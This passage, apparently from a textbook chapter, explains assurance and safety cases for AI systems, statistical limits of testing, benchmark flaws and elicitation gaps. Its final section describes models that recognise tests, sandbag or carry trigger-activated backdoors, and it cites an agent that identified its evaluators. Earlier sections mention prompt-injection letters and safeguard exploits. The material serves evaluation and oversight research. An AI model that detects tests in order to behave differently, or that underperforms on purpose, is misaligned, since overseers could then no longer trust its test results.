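The test report alone is not enough to support this claim, because it shows only that the system missed 3 of 300 urgent films on one occasion. The supplier therefore adds three sub-claims: on films like those in the test, the system misses at most 3 per cent of the urgent ones; the radiologists who labelled the test films identified the urgent ones correctly; and the hospital has installed the version and settings that the testers used. If all three are true, the supplier argues, the system will perform in use as it did in the test.

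The hospital now asks a reviewer to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) distinguishes two kinds. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak, or too loosely connected to the claim, to justify that much confidence in it. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false.

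The reviewer finds an undercutting defeater by asking where the supplier got its training films. Some came from this hospital's own archive, so the training data may include some of the test patients. The system's score would then partly reflect memory. The test report is still accurate, but it is no longer good evidence of how the system performs on new patients. The supplier compares patient numbers and finds that 20 of the 300 urgent test films came from patients in the training data. After it removes them, all three misses are among the remaining 280 films, a miss rate of 1.1 per cent. The supplier adds a fourth sub-claim, that the test and training data have no patients in common.

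A month's trial then produces a rebutting defeater. Radiologists read every film promptly, whatever the system said about it, and found that the system had missed 8 of 100 urgent films, far more than the claim allows. Seven of the eight came from a scanner that the hospital bought after it collected the test films. That scanner produced 20 of the 100 urgent films, and the system missed only one of the 80 from older machines.

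The supplier cannot rebut this, so both the system and the claim have to change. The hospital sends films from the new scanner straight to a radiologist, and the supplier limits the claim to the older machines. The supplier also adds a fifth sub-claim, that the films reaching the system will resemble the test films. The case had needed this sub-claim from the start.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
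| 1. On films like those in the test, the system misses at most 3% of urgent ones | Revised test report: 3 of 280 missed |
| 2. The radiologists labelled the test films correctly | Their separate labels, and a record of how a third radiologist settled disagreements |
| 3. The installed version and settings are those that the testers used | Matching cryptographic hashes and a copy of the settings |
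| 4. The test and training data have no patients in common | A comparison of patient numbers |
| 5. Films reaching the system will resemble the test films | The rule that diverts films from the new scanner, the trial log, and a hospital policy of testing the system before connecting any new machine |

The hospital ends up with a narrower claim than the supplier first offered, and a better reason to believe it.

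### Assurance 2.0 and the search for doubts

Robin Bloomfield (City, University of London, and the consultancy Adelard) and John Rushby (the research institute SRI International) designed Assurance 2.0 to make this kind of attack a routine part of writing a case. They require a justified belief to be indefeasible, meaning that the people who hold it have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some residual doubt is unavoidable, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept it if people have examined it and consciously decided to live with it.

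Bloomfield and Rushby also ask for stricter reasoning. In many assurance cases the sub-claims only make the claim above them likely. They want the sub-claims to guarantee it wherever possible, because any gap between the two can leave a doubt unnoticed. Closing the gap often takes a side claim, which states the condition under which the step from sub-claims to claim is valid. In the X-ray case, the side claim would be that the five sub-claims cover everything that could make the system do worse in use than in the test. The supplier would need evidence for that too, such as a record of how it searched for other causes. If it has none, a placeholder side claim, in effect "something missing here", keeps the gap visible.

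Evidence has to pass a further test, which is whether it would look different if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss several measures of this. One, from the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, is

(P(E|C) − P(E|¬C)) / (P(E|C) + P(E|¬C))

Here P(E|C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E|¬C) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose the X-ray supplier offers a certificate showing that it follows a documented development process. The probability of having such a certificate might be 0.9 for a supplier with a good system and 0.8 for a supplier with a poor one. The measure is then 0.1 / 1.7, or about 0.06, so the certificate adds little support for the claim. A low miss rate on new patients might have a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false, which gives 0.75 / 0.85, or about 0.88. Bloomfield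 and Rushby do not generally recommend calculating such numbers, and think that judging the probabilities in terms like "low" and "high" brings most of the benefit.

In their example, asking the question exposes loose wording. An analyst supports a claim about a system's reliability by stating that it "passed N tests". An unreliable system would also pass N tests eventually, if nobody counted the failures along the way. The analyst has to rewrite the statement as "the system handled N successive demands without a failure, and had no failures at any other time".

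Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest a countercase, in which a separate team argues that the main claim is false. That team has the easier job because it needs only one strong defeater, much as an attacker needs only one vulnerability.

Later work concentrates on how to handle defeaters once someone finds them. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, treat a case as incomplete until its writers have dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasons for including a defeater, and especially for dismissing one, so that reviewers can check them. Without such a record, an outsider could not tell whether the X-ray supplier had investigated the overlap between its training and test data or dismissed it without investigating.

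Nobody can prove that an assurance case meets the demanding standard of indefeasibility. A reviewer can show that a case falls short by finding a new and serious doubt, but a reviewer who finds none learns something about the case only if they searched well.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

In 2024, researchers began adapting safety cases to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. *Safety Cases* (2024) listed sixteen arguments a developer might use. It rated each on whether it was practical, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would still work for very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

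In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) described a process in which the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator makes the decision. They also sketched a case for a model open to anyone with a free online account. The objective was to keep the probability of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million a year. No test could measure so small a probability, so the sketch relied on an inability argument, which holds that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tries. Experts would set red lines for dangerous capabilities, and evaluations would show that the model did not cross them. The case would lapse once the model had improved beyond a stated margin. They offered the sketch as an illustration and did not claim that it was sound.

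An inability argument also becomes unusable once models improve enough to do the dangerous thing. The developer then has to argue that safeguards will prevent the harm or that the model will not use the capability, and both claims are harder to support.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, made safety cases a research programme. In 2024 it planned to write sketches of safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed, so that researchers could find flaws before anyone had to rely on such a case. It warned that the sketches would have to assume the results of experiments nobody had yet done. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues later wrote for the institute, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, that researchers still could not write "full and correct safety cases" for frontier systems.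 The open problems they listed included how to word the main claim, how to quantify confidence, and how far to rely on evaluations of a model's capabilities.

These early cases mostly concerned the model by itself. Habli and colleagues at York object that harm depends on the system around a model and on the people who use it. Their BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument links four arguments. One covers ethics, including who benefits and who bears the risk. Another covers the whole system in its setting, including its monitoring and human oversight. The other two cover the models inside the system, one for models built for a single purpose and one for general-purpose models.

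One example of the system argument concerns a satellite that uses AI to detect wildfires. The analysts began with two hazards, that emergency services might miss a fire or go to one that did not exist. From these they derived the requirements that the service identify 95 per cent of the active wildfires the satellite recorded, locate each to within 200 metres, alert the emergency services within three hours of the fire's start, and raise no more false alarms than an existing service, which averaged 52 a month. A reviewer can therefore dispute the reasoning behind the 95 per cent figure. In the York diagrams, a small black square on a link indicates a separate argument about confidence, such as why the analysts believe they found every hazard.

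Lee and colleagues, at the Australian science agency CSIRO and the University of Ottawa, take a more practical approach, offering reusable templates and sorting the contents of AI safety cases into types. Claims, for example, may assert a property, set a constraint or concern a capability, and arguments may compare a system with a baseline or reason from its risks. They also explain why the older method is harder to apply to AI. Developers discover many of a language model's capabilities only after training, whereas engineers specify a railway signal before they build it. Evaluators often have no agreed right answer to test against, so they compare the system with people or with an older system that nobody formally certified. A supplier may also change a model without notifying the companies that build products on it. For the hospital's record-summarising assistant, such a change could invalidate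 the sub-claim that the tested and installed versions are the same.

Feakins and colleagues think that much frontier AI work uses the term "safety case" without enough of the method. In their account, this work tests whether a finished model shows dangerous behaviour, whereas a traditional safety case begins before development and continues until the system's retirement. They compare AI models with aircraft engines, which are safe because their designers make careful decisions throughout development. The tests before release are only one step in the argument. They also criticise a template from AISI researchers that places evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument to connect the two.

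The complaint about missing arguments is easy to accept because it describes the same fault as putting the X-ray test report directly under the main claim. The comparison with engines is less convincing. Engineers understand how the shape of a blade affects its strength, but an AI developer often cannot predict how a choice of training data will affect a model's behaviour. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence for a language model than for an engine, and the argument has to rely more on tests of the finished model. The developer's decisions still matter because they can affect how much the test results show. If a developer trained a model to do well on the evaluations cited in its safety case, the results would be much weaker evidence, and a reviewer who saw only those results would not know this.

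### How doubt accumulates

Suppose the hospital's reviewer is 95 per cent confident in each of the five sub-claims in the repaired X-ray case. The main claim needs all five. If they are independent, the probability that all are true is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.77

If the reviewer does not know how the sub-claims depend on one another, only a range follows. At worst, the five doubts of 5 per cent never coincide, so they add up to 25 per cent and leave 75 per cent confidence. At best, the sub-claims either all hold or all fail together, and confidence is 95 per cent. For n sub-claims with confidences c₁ to cₙ, the general rule is

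max(0, c₁ + … + cₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ confidence in all of them ≤ the smallest of c₁ to cₙ

To be 95 per cent sure that all five independent sub-claims are true, the reviewer would have to be about 99 per cent sure of each. If a case has twenty independent sub-claims and the reviewer is 95 per cent sure of each, the reviewer can be only about 36 per cent sure that all of them are true. If the sub-claims may not be independent, that figure could be as low as zero.

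These figures describe confidence that the premises are all true. The main claim might be true even if a premise were false, because an untested version of the software might work as well as the tested one. The calculation also makes repairing an argument seem to weaken it. The X-ray case had three sub-claims before the reviewer challenged it, and at 95 per cent each they give 86 per cent. Adding two more sub-claims lowers that to 77 per cent, although the doubts they address existed before anyone wrote them down.

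Bloomfield and Rushby once used both the product and the sum of doubts as general methods. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they no longer recommend either for general use, because both give very low figures for large cases and take little account of how the argument works. Sub-claims can support a claim in different ways, and the calculation should follow the way they do it:

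- Two different methods may support the same claim. If testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program has no unreachable code and an independent analysis gives 90 per cent, the claim fails only if both are wrong. The remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 per cent.
- Each sub-claim may cover a separate part of the risk. The overall confidence is then an average, weighted by how much of the risk each part represents.
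- Each sub-claim may depend on the one before it. The right calculation is then a product in which each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

The next step in each case is to multiply the result by the confidence in the side claim. In the first example, 90 per cent confidence that the two methods are independent reduces the result from 99.5 per cent to just under 90 per cent.

Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in part of a frontier AI case. The claim was that the developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. That required monitoring to detect any new kind of cyberattack within a day, staff to revise the safety case within five days, and the developer to take the system offline within one more day. Barrett and colleagues estimated the probabilities of these steps at 48, 81 and 56 per cent. Multiplying them gives about 22 per cent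 overall, while the sum-of-doubts method gives zero. Bloomfield and Rushby later pointed out that each step depends on the one before, so multiplying the estimates is the correct calculation. The three estimates are still personal judgements, but a developer could use them to see that detection is the weakest step.

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a 2016 NASA study published in a journal the following year, Graydon and Holloway examined twelve earlier methods. Most of the proposals were supported by an example in which the answer looked plausible. When Graydon and Holloway varied the examples, nine of the twelve methods gave implausible answers. Only two of the methods had undergone any empirical assessment.

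In one counterexample, a system is safe if its makers have eliminated two listed hazards and the list is complete. When confidence that the list is complete falls from 85 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the confidence in safety that the method calculates falls only from 89.5 to 86.4 per cent. In another counterexample, which concerns averaging, two sub-claims rated at 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5 per cent. If someone divides the stronger one into ten parts and rates each at 95 per cent, the average rises to 90.9 per cent without any new evidence.

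Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these results because people must judge the argument logically sound before they calculate anything. An assessor would reject the case with the doubtful hazard list at that stage. They add that each part of the divided sub-claim has less evidence behind it and so should get a lower rating. The reply is fair, but it shifts the difficult work from the formula to the assessor, who has to notice the bad premise and lower the ratings. Graydon and Holloway wanted controlled experiments or historical studies showing that such figures are trustworthy, but Bloomfield and Rushby support their new method with worked examples.

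Both verbal and numerical estimates of risk can mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that the planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion took the words "fair chance" to mean different things. They also recall that before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather. In an AI safety case, the safest use of numerical estimates is probably to find the sub-claims that most affect the result. A regulator should be wary of a developer that offers a single percentage as proof that its system is safe.

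### The Nimrod and confirmation bias

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, which BAE Systems had drawn up for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for thirty years, and had written the safety case to document that belief. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his judgement that the case "missed the key dangers" and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

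According to the review, BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified when it presented the work as finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016) that the method itself invites this failure through confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers asked to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons to think so. Leveson would have them try to show that it is unsafe. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult,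 and perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

Reviewers may come to share the bias too. In *NYTimes* (2014), an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae restated Leveson's concern that regulators who read a persuasive case adopt the mindset of the people who wrote it. Peter Ladkin asked in reply why the engineers who certify civil aircraft under a different system did not suffer badly from the same bias. Another message on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, noted that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and its author saw no sign of systematic bias. These replies suggest that safety cases may be no worse than the alternative, but the bias could still affect both systems.

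Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, accept confirmation bias as a credible objection. They reject some others, such as the complaint that engineers only write the case at the end of development. Assurance 2.0 is partly a response to Leveson, because its defeaters and countercases require someone to argue against the claim. How well this works depends largely on who does it. An employee whose bonus depends on the product's release may unintentionally write a weak countercase that looks just as thorough as an honest one.

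A broader objection is that nobody has good evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues concede in the BIG paper that industries adopted them because they seemed sensible. Buhl, Sett and colleagues note that practitioners mostly consider them effective, though practitioners are not neutral judges of their own methods. A controlled comparison would be hard because serious accidents are rare and countries that require safety cases differ from others in many ways. The X-ray example supports a more modest defence of safety cases. The supplier set out its argument, which gave the reviewer something specific to challenge, and the challenge uncovered a real problem with the new scanner. Another reviewer might have found the problem from the trial data alone.

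### What an outside reviewer can test

A reviewer can check a lot using only the document. They can check that the claim names the version, the setting and the period, and that its threshold follows from a stated harm. At each step, they can ask whether the claim could be false even if all its sub-claims were true. Asking this would have shown that the first X-ray case lacked a sub-claim that future films would resemble the test films. The reviewer can also ask how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were false, recalculate the confidence figures, and read the reasons for dismissing defeaters.

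Other checks need access to the underlying material. The hospital's reviewer could compare patient numbers in the training and test data only if the supplier handed over both lists. If the supplier had just said that the two sets did not overlap, the reviewer would have had to take the fourth sub-claim on trust, however well the case was argued. Outside groups that now review AI developers' risk reports face the same limit.

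Some parts of a case remain judgements even when a reviewer has full access. No record can show that a list of hazards is complete, so a reviewer can only examine how people compiled it and try to add to it. Negative evidence, such as a red team's failure to break a safeguard, also requires judgement. AISI points out that such a failure counts as evidence only if there are separate grounds for believing the team was capable and had a reason to try. Predictions about next year's patients, or about how people will use a model after release, also rest on assumptions that only later monitoring can check.

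The hospital and its regulator must still decide whether a 3 per cent miss rate is low enough, as with the earlier 2 per cent limit.

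## What test results can and cannot prove

Much of the evidence in an assurance case is test results. In the X-ray case, a result of 3 misses in 280 urgent films has to support a claim about the next twelve months. Statisticians can calculate from this result how high the miss rate over those months could plausibly be, but the calculation depends on assumptions that are reasonable for an X-ray sorter and often false for a general-purpose AI model.

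### The rule of three

Take a test with no failures at all. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use, and testers draw n of those inputs at random. The system has a probability of 1 − p of handling any one of them correctly. If the trials are independent, it has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of handling all n. A higher failure rate makes a clean result less likely, so the testers look for the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

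(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is 1 per cent after 300 trials and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. To support the claim that fewer than one malicious letter in 10,000 makes a hospital's record-summarising assistant leak data, testers would need about 30,000 such letters without a single leak.

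The 95 per cent is how often the method gives a correct bound, and it holds only if the testers report every test they run. A system that fails on 1 per cent of inputs still gets through a 300-trial test without a failure about one time in twenty. A supplier who keeps repeating the test on fresh inputs has about an even chance of getting such a result within fourteen attempts, so a reviewer should ask how many tests the supplier ran.

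### The X-ray results again

Each failure raises the bound. When failures are rare, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two, 7.8 after three and 11.8 after six. The exact calculation gives these bounds for the hospital's four original tests:

| Measure | Result | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent films missed | 3 of 300 | 1% | 2.6% | 2% |
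| Non-urgent films flagged | 270 of 2,700 | 10% | 11% | 15% |
| Urgent films from portable machines missed | 6 of 200 | 3% | 5.8% | 4% |
| Failures to turn the sorting off within 10 seconds | 0 of 50 | 0% | 5.8% | 0% |

Only the false-alarm result meets its limit with 95 per cent confidence. A system with a true miss rate of 2 per cent would still miss three or fewer of 300 urgent films about 15 per cent of the time. If the hospital tested 600 urgent films and the system missed six, the observed miss rate would still be 1 per cent, but its upper bound would fall to 1.97 per cent, just under the limit. The off switch worked on all 50 attempts, but it could still fail as often as one time in 17.

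None of this shows that the system breaks its limits. The best estimate of its miss rate is still 1 per cent. But the hospital had required only that the miss rate in a sample be 2 per cent or less, which is easier to achieve than evidence that the true rate is that low. The supplier was more careful later, when it claimed only that the true rate was no more than 3 per cent, since 3 misses in 280 films give an upper bound of 2.7 per cent.

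### Failures too rare to test for

Under the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is tiny takes a very large amount of testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft software system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing. Testers with one copy would wait more than a million years to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

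Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no earlier knowledge of a program should believe after watching it run for t₀ hours without failure. In their model, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50 per cent chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and only a 10 per cent chance of surviving another 9,000. For a 50 per cent chance of surviving another billion hours, it must first be observed running for a billion hours without failure.

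Finding and fixing faults during the test helps less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time afterwards.

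Airliners nevertheless fly safely, under a requirement of no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that regulators combine testing with engineers' detailed reasons, based on the design, for believing that the software contains no dangerous faults. If these reasons justify 95 per cent confidence, n hours of testing without failure can support a prediction of about 10n more. The manufacturer can also gather evidence in stages. For the few aircraft flying in the first year, a prediction covering 100,000 hours might be enough, which requires 10,000 hours of testing, and experience from that year then supports the prediction for the next. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the tenfold prediction can be justified for systems built on machine learning, because nobody understands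 their inner workings well enough to supply the reasons.

A developer's record of good results is a weak substitute. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of success, and only if it resembles the earlier ones.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research organisation RAND. They started from the human record of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, an operator would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure such a death rate to within 20 per cent, the fleet would need 8.8 billion miles and about 400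 years. They concluded that companies could not establish the cars' safety by test driving before selling them.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It accumulated those miles by carrying passengers, so the evidence came too late to inform the decision to let the cars carry them. The mileage is enough to measure more common harms. Waymo counts about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected under its benchmark for human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study also found fewer crashes, with 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

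Testers of language models can run thousands of copies at once, so they can often complete far more trials than an aircraft maker can. Butler and Finelli accepted that fast testing can work for systems that receive few inputs in normal use. But someone also has to decide whether each output is right, and they noted that this often takes much longer than producing it. For example, a million summaries of patient records are of little use as test results until someone has compared them with the records.

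### Whether the test resembles use

All these bounds assume that the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs the system will receive in use. The hospital's bound of 2.7 per cent was correct for films like those in its trial, but the system missed 7 of 20 urgent films from the new scanner. A larger test on films from the old machines would have lowered the bound without revealing the problem.

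Waymo's record has a similar gap, because its human benchmark covers surface streets but not freeways. On 11 November 2026, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after three of them had entered an active construction closure and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that regulators called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to Waymo, there were no injuries or collisions, so these incidents would not have appeared in its injury statistics anyway. Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that the software had also kept changing while the miles accumulated.

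Testers of a general-purpose language model have no settled population of inputs to sample from, because nobody can list the model's uses in advance. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a reliability figure for a program applies only to a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert it to another. The Singapore Consensus on research priorities in AI safety (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that there are still consistent gaps between AI agents' benchmark results and the real tasks they can do reliably. It advises evaluators to record the system version, its tools and surroundings, and the assumptions that connect the test to the risk. Readers can then at least see which uses the test left out.

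### Whether the trials are independent

Suppose testers write 30 malicious letters for the hospital's assistant and make ten versions of each by changing names and dates. None of the 300 succeeds. If the ten versions of a letter always succeed or fail together, the testers have really run only 30 trials, and the upper bound on the success rate is about 10 per cent rather than 1 per cent.

Usually the versions agree only partly. With groups of m related trials and a correlation of r between the results within a group, the effective number of trials is approximately

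n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 300 letters in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 300 / 5.5, or about 55 independent trials, and a bound of roughly 5.5 per cent. Because a language model's answers vary, running one letter 300 times measures how often that letter works, but it gives no information about other letters.

Failures in use are also correlated. If every hospital runs the same model, a letter that makes it leak records at one hospital will probably work at the others. A failure rate of one in a thousand could therefore mean small incidents scattered over a year, or one bad week in which every hospital leaks records.

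### When someone searches for the failure

The rule of three applies to random inputs, but an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. Suppose 3,000 random malicious letters have all failed, so the upper bound on the success rate is 0.1 per cent. If the true rate is that high, an attacker who sends 1,000 letters of the same kind has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A capable attacker will do better by learning from each failure.

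Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 competition in which participants found more than 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use. The result shows that people who search for failures find them in large numbers, but it doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary users, who are not trying to break anything. Bengio and colleagues also report that developers have greatly increased the effort needed to get past their safeguards.

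The effort testers put in is therefore usually a better measure of security than the percentage of attacks that succeeded. If five specialists with full access to the documentation found no working letter in four weeks, a hospital can compare that with the attackers it expects. A result of no successes in 3,000 letters is hard to interpret without knowing who wrote them.

### Whether the score measures the property

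A test is valid for a property when its scores reflect that property. Researchers in psychology and education call this construct validity. The X-ray test has a small weakness here, because if both radiologists who label a film miss the same collapsed lung, the system can miss it too without lowering its score.

SWE-bench Verified was a much larger failure. It consists of 500 programming problems from real fault reports in open-source software. A model receives the report and the existing code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies hidden tests. Developers widely used its scores to compare models. The benchmark also had a role in safety, since OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the ability to do software tasks unaided as a key component of one of the company's risk levels.

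In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that engineers examined 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some hidden tests rejected correct repairs for not following details that the problem never mentioned. One test, for instance, required a function named exactly "get_annotation". Others checked for extra features that nobody had requested.

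The models had also seen some of the answers in training. Every model OpenAI probed could reproduce the repair or the problem's wording for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced a problem's description and exact repair from the problem's identification number alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions.

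The faulty tests lowered scores and the remembered answers raised them, so nobody could tell how much of a score reflected skill. More trials would not have removed these distortions. A score of 80 per cent on 500 problems has a sampling error of about 3.5 percentage points either way, but the audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16 per cent of the set.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of that top score came from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests that covered so little that an incomplete repair could pass. OpenAI warns that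 such flaws can also make safety cases misleading.

An auditor who receives a benchmark score should ask to see a sample of the tasks, the answers and the marking. The auditor may learn more from reading just fifty failures and fifty passes than from a narrower confidence interval.

### Finding a capability and failing to find it

Tests for dangerous capabilities can show that a model has an ability more easily than they can show that it lacks one. If a model writes a working attack on a well-defended computer system during a test, the testers only have to rule out luck, help from a person and a remembered answer to conclude that the model can do it. Later failures would not change that conclusion. If the model fails the test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have drawn it out.

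Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full capability, and the elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what the model could do with the best methods available. The gap can arise because the model refuses a request it could fulfil, or because it needs a search tool, a longer time limit, better instructions or more attempts. A model that succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts will probably fail a single trial, but over 50 independent attempts it has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. The 92 per cent figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can check results automatically.

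The value of a negative result depends on how likely the test was to find the capability if it exists. Suppose experts think there is a 50 per cent chance that a model can help with a certain attack. If the testers' methods would reveal that ability 95 per cent of the time, a negative result lowers the probability to about 5 per cent. If the methods would reveal it only 60 per cent of the time, the probability is still about 29 per cent.

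Bengio and colleagues list ways evaluators can narrow the gap, including giving models tools, making small changes to their weights, and testing "helpful-only" versions, which developers have not trained to refuse. For a model whose weights anyone can download, they say a worst-case test has to include deliberately retraining it for harm, which few evaluators do. None of these methods can rule out the existence of a better one, and a model that recognises a test and underperforms on purpose would defeat many of them.

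Bengio and colleagues conclude that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour found in a test is only a lower bound on the worst possible. Some developers have warned that they could not exclude dangerous biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their own models. A careful evaluator would therefore report that a team with stated skills, tools and time did not get the model to do something. That claim is useful, but it becomes weaker as elicitation methods improve, even if the model stays the same.

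### What formal proof adds

A formal proof avoids the problem of sampling. Engineers describe a program and a required property mathematically, then show that the property holds for every input the description allows, including any an attacker might choose.

In the hospital's assistant, ordinary code decides which records the language model can open. Engineers could prove that this code releases only the record the doctor has selected, whatever the model requests. A malicious letter might still mislead the model, but the model could not obtain another patient's record through that code. Nobody could prove in the same way that the assistant's summaries are accurate, because nobody has a mathematical definition of an accurate summary.

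Littlewood and Strigini identified two problems with proofs. The first is that a proof may contain an error. They expected better techniques to make such errors much less common, and software that checks each step has since done so. The second, more fundamental problem is that a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. For example, if a clerk has filed two patients under one number, the proven code will release both patients' data while working exactly as specified.

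Researchers can also prove limited facts about a small neural network, for example that no change in brightness below a stated size will change its output for a particular film. The proof would not cover other films or a new scanner. Bengio and colleagues say current methods cannot give strong assurances about how frontier systems will behave. They see more promise in proofs about the code that AI writes, the software around a model and the measures that contain it.

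To take advantage of this, Bloomfield and Rushby propose surrounding an AI component with simpler guards that block dangerous actions, so that the safety argument depends on the guards and as little as possible on the AI. The record-access code is a guard of this kind, and it works because it needs only a patient number and a list of permissions. A guard that stops a self-driving car from hitting a cyclist has to locate the cyclist, which usually requires machine learning too.

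## When an AI model behaves differently under test

When a laboratory tests a lift cable or a payroll program, it assumes that the product will behave the same way in use. A cable cannot detect that it is being tested. The rule of three relies on the same assumption, because it applies a single failure rate to both testing and use.

Volkswagen violated this assumption. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and to run their pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

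An AI model can react to a test even if nobody has programmed it to, because the test consists of text that the model reads. An invented company name or an oddly empty computer may be enough to indicate a test. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

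Recall the 3,000 malicious letters that all failed to make the hospital's assistant leak data, which put the upper bound on its leak rate at 0.1 per cent. But suppose the model recognises a share r of the n letters as tests and is careful only with those. The other letters are the only ones that show how it behaves in use, so the bound becomes

3 / (n × (1 − r))

If r is 90 per cent, only 300 letters count and the bound rises to 1 per cent. If the model recognises every letter, the test gives no bound. The testers do not know r, and they cannot learn it by sending more letters of the same kind.

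Three different things can make a model's behaviour in a test unrepresentative:

- Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. This does not distort the results if the model then behaves as usual.
- Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. A model might do it after recognising a test of dangerous abilities, or because someone trained it to. A low score can also have an innocent cause, such as poor elicitation.
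- A backdoor is a behaviour that a developer, or someone else with influence over the training, has hidden in the model and that appears only in response to a trigger. The model need not recognise a test, because ordinary test inputs do not contain the trigger.

### Models that adapt to the person asking

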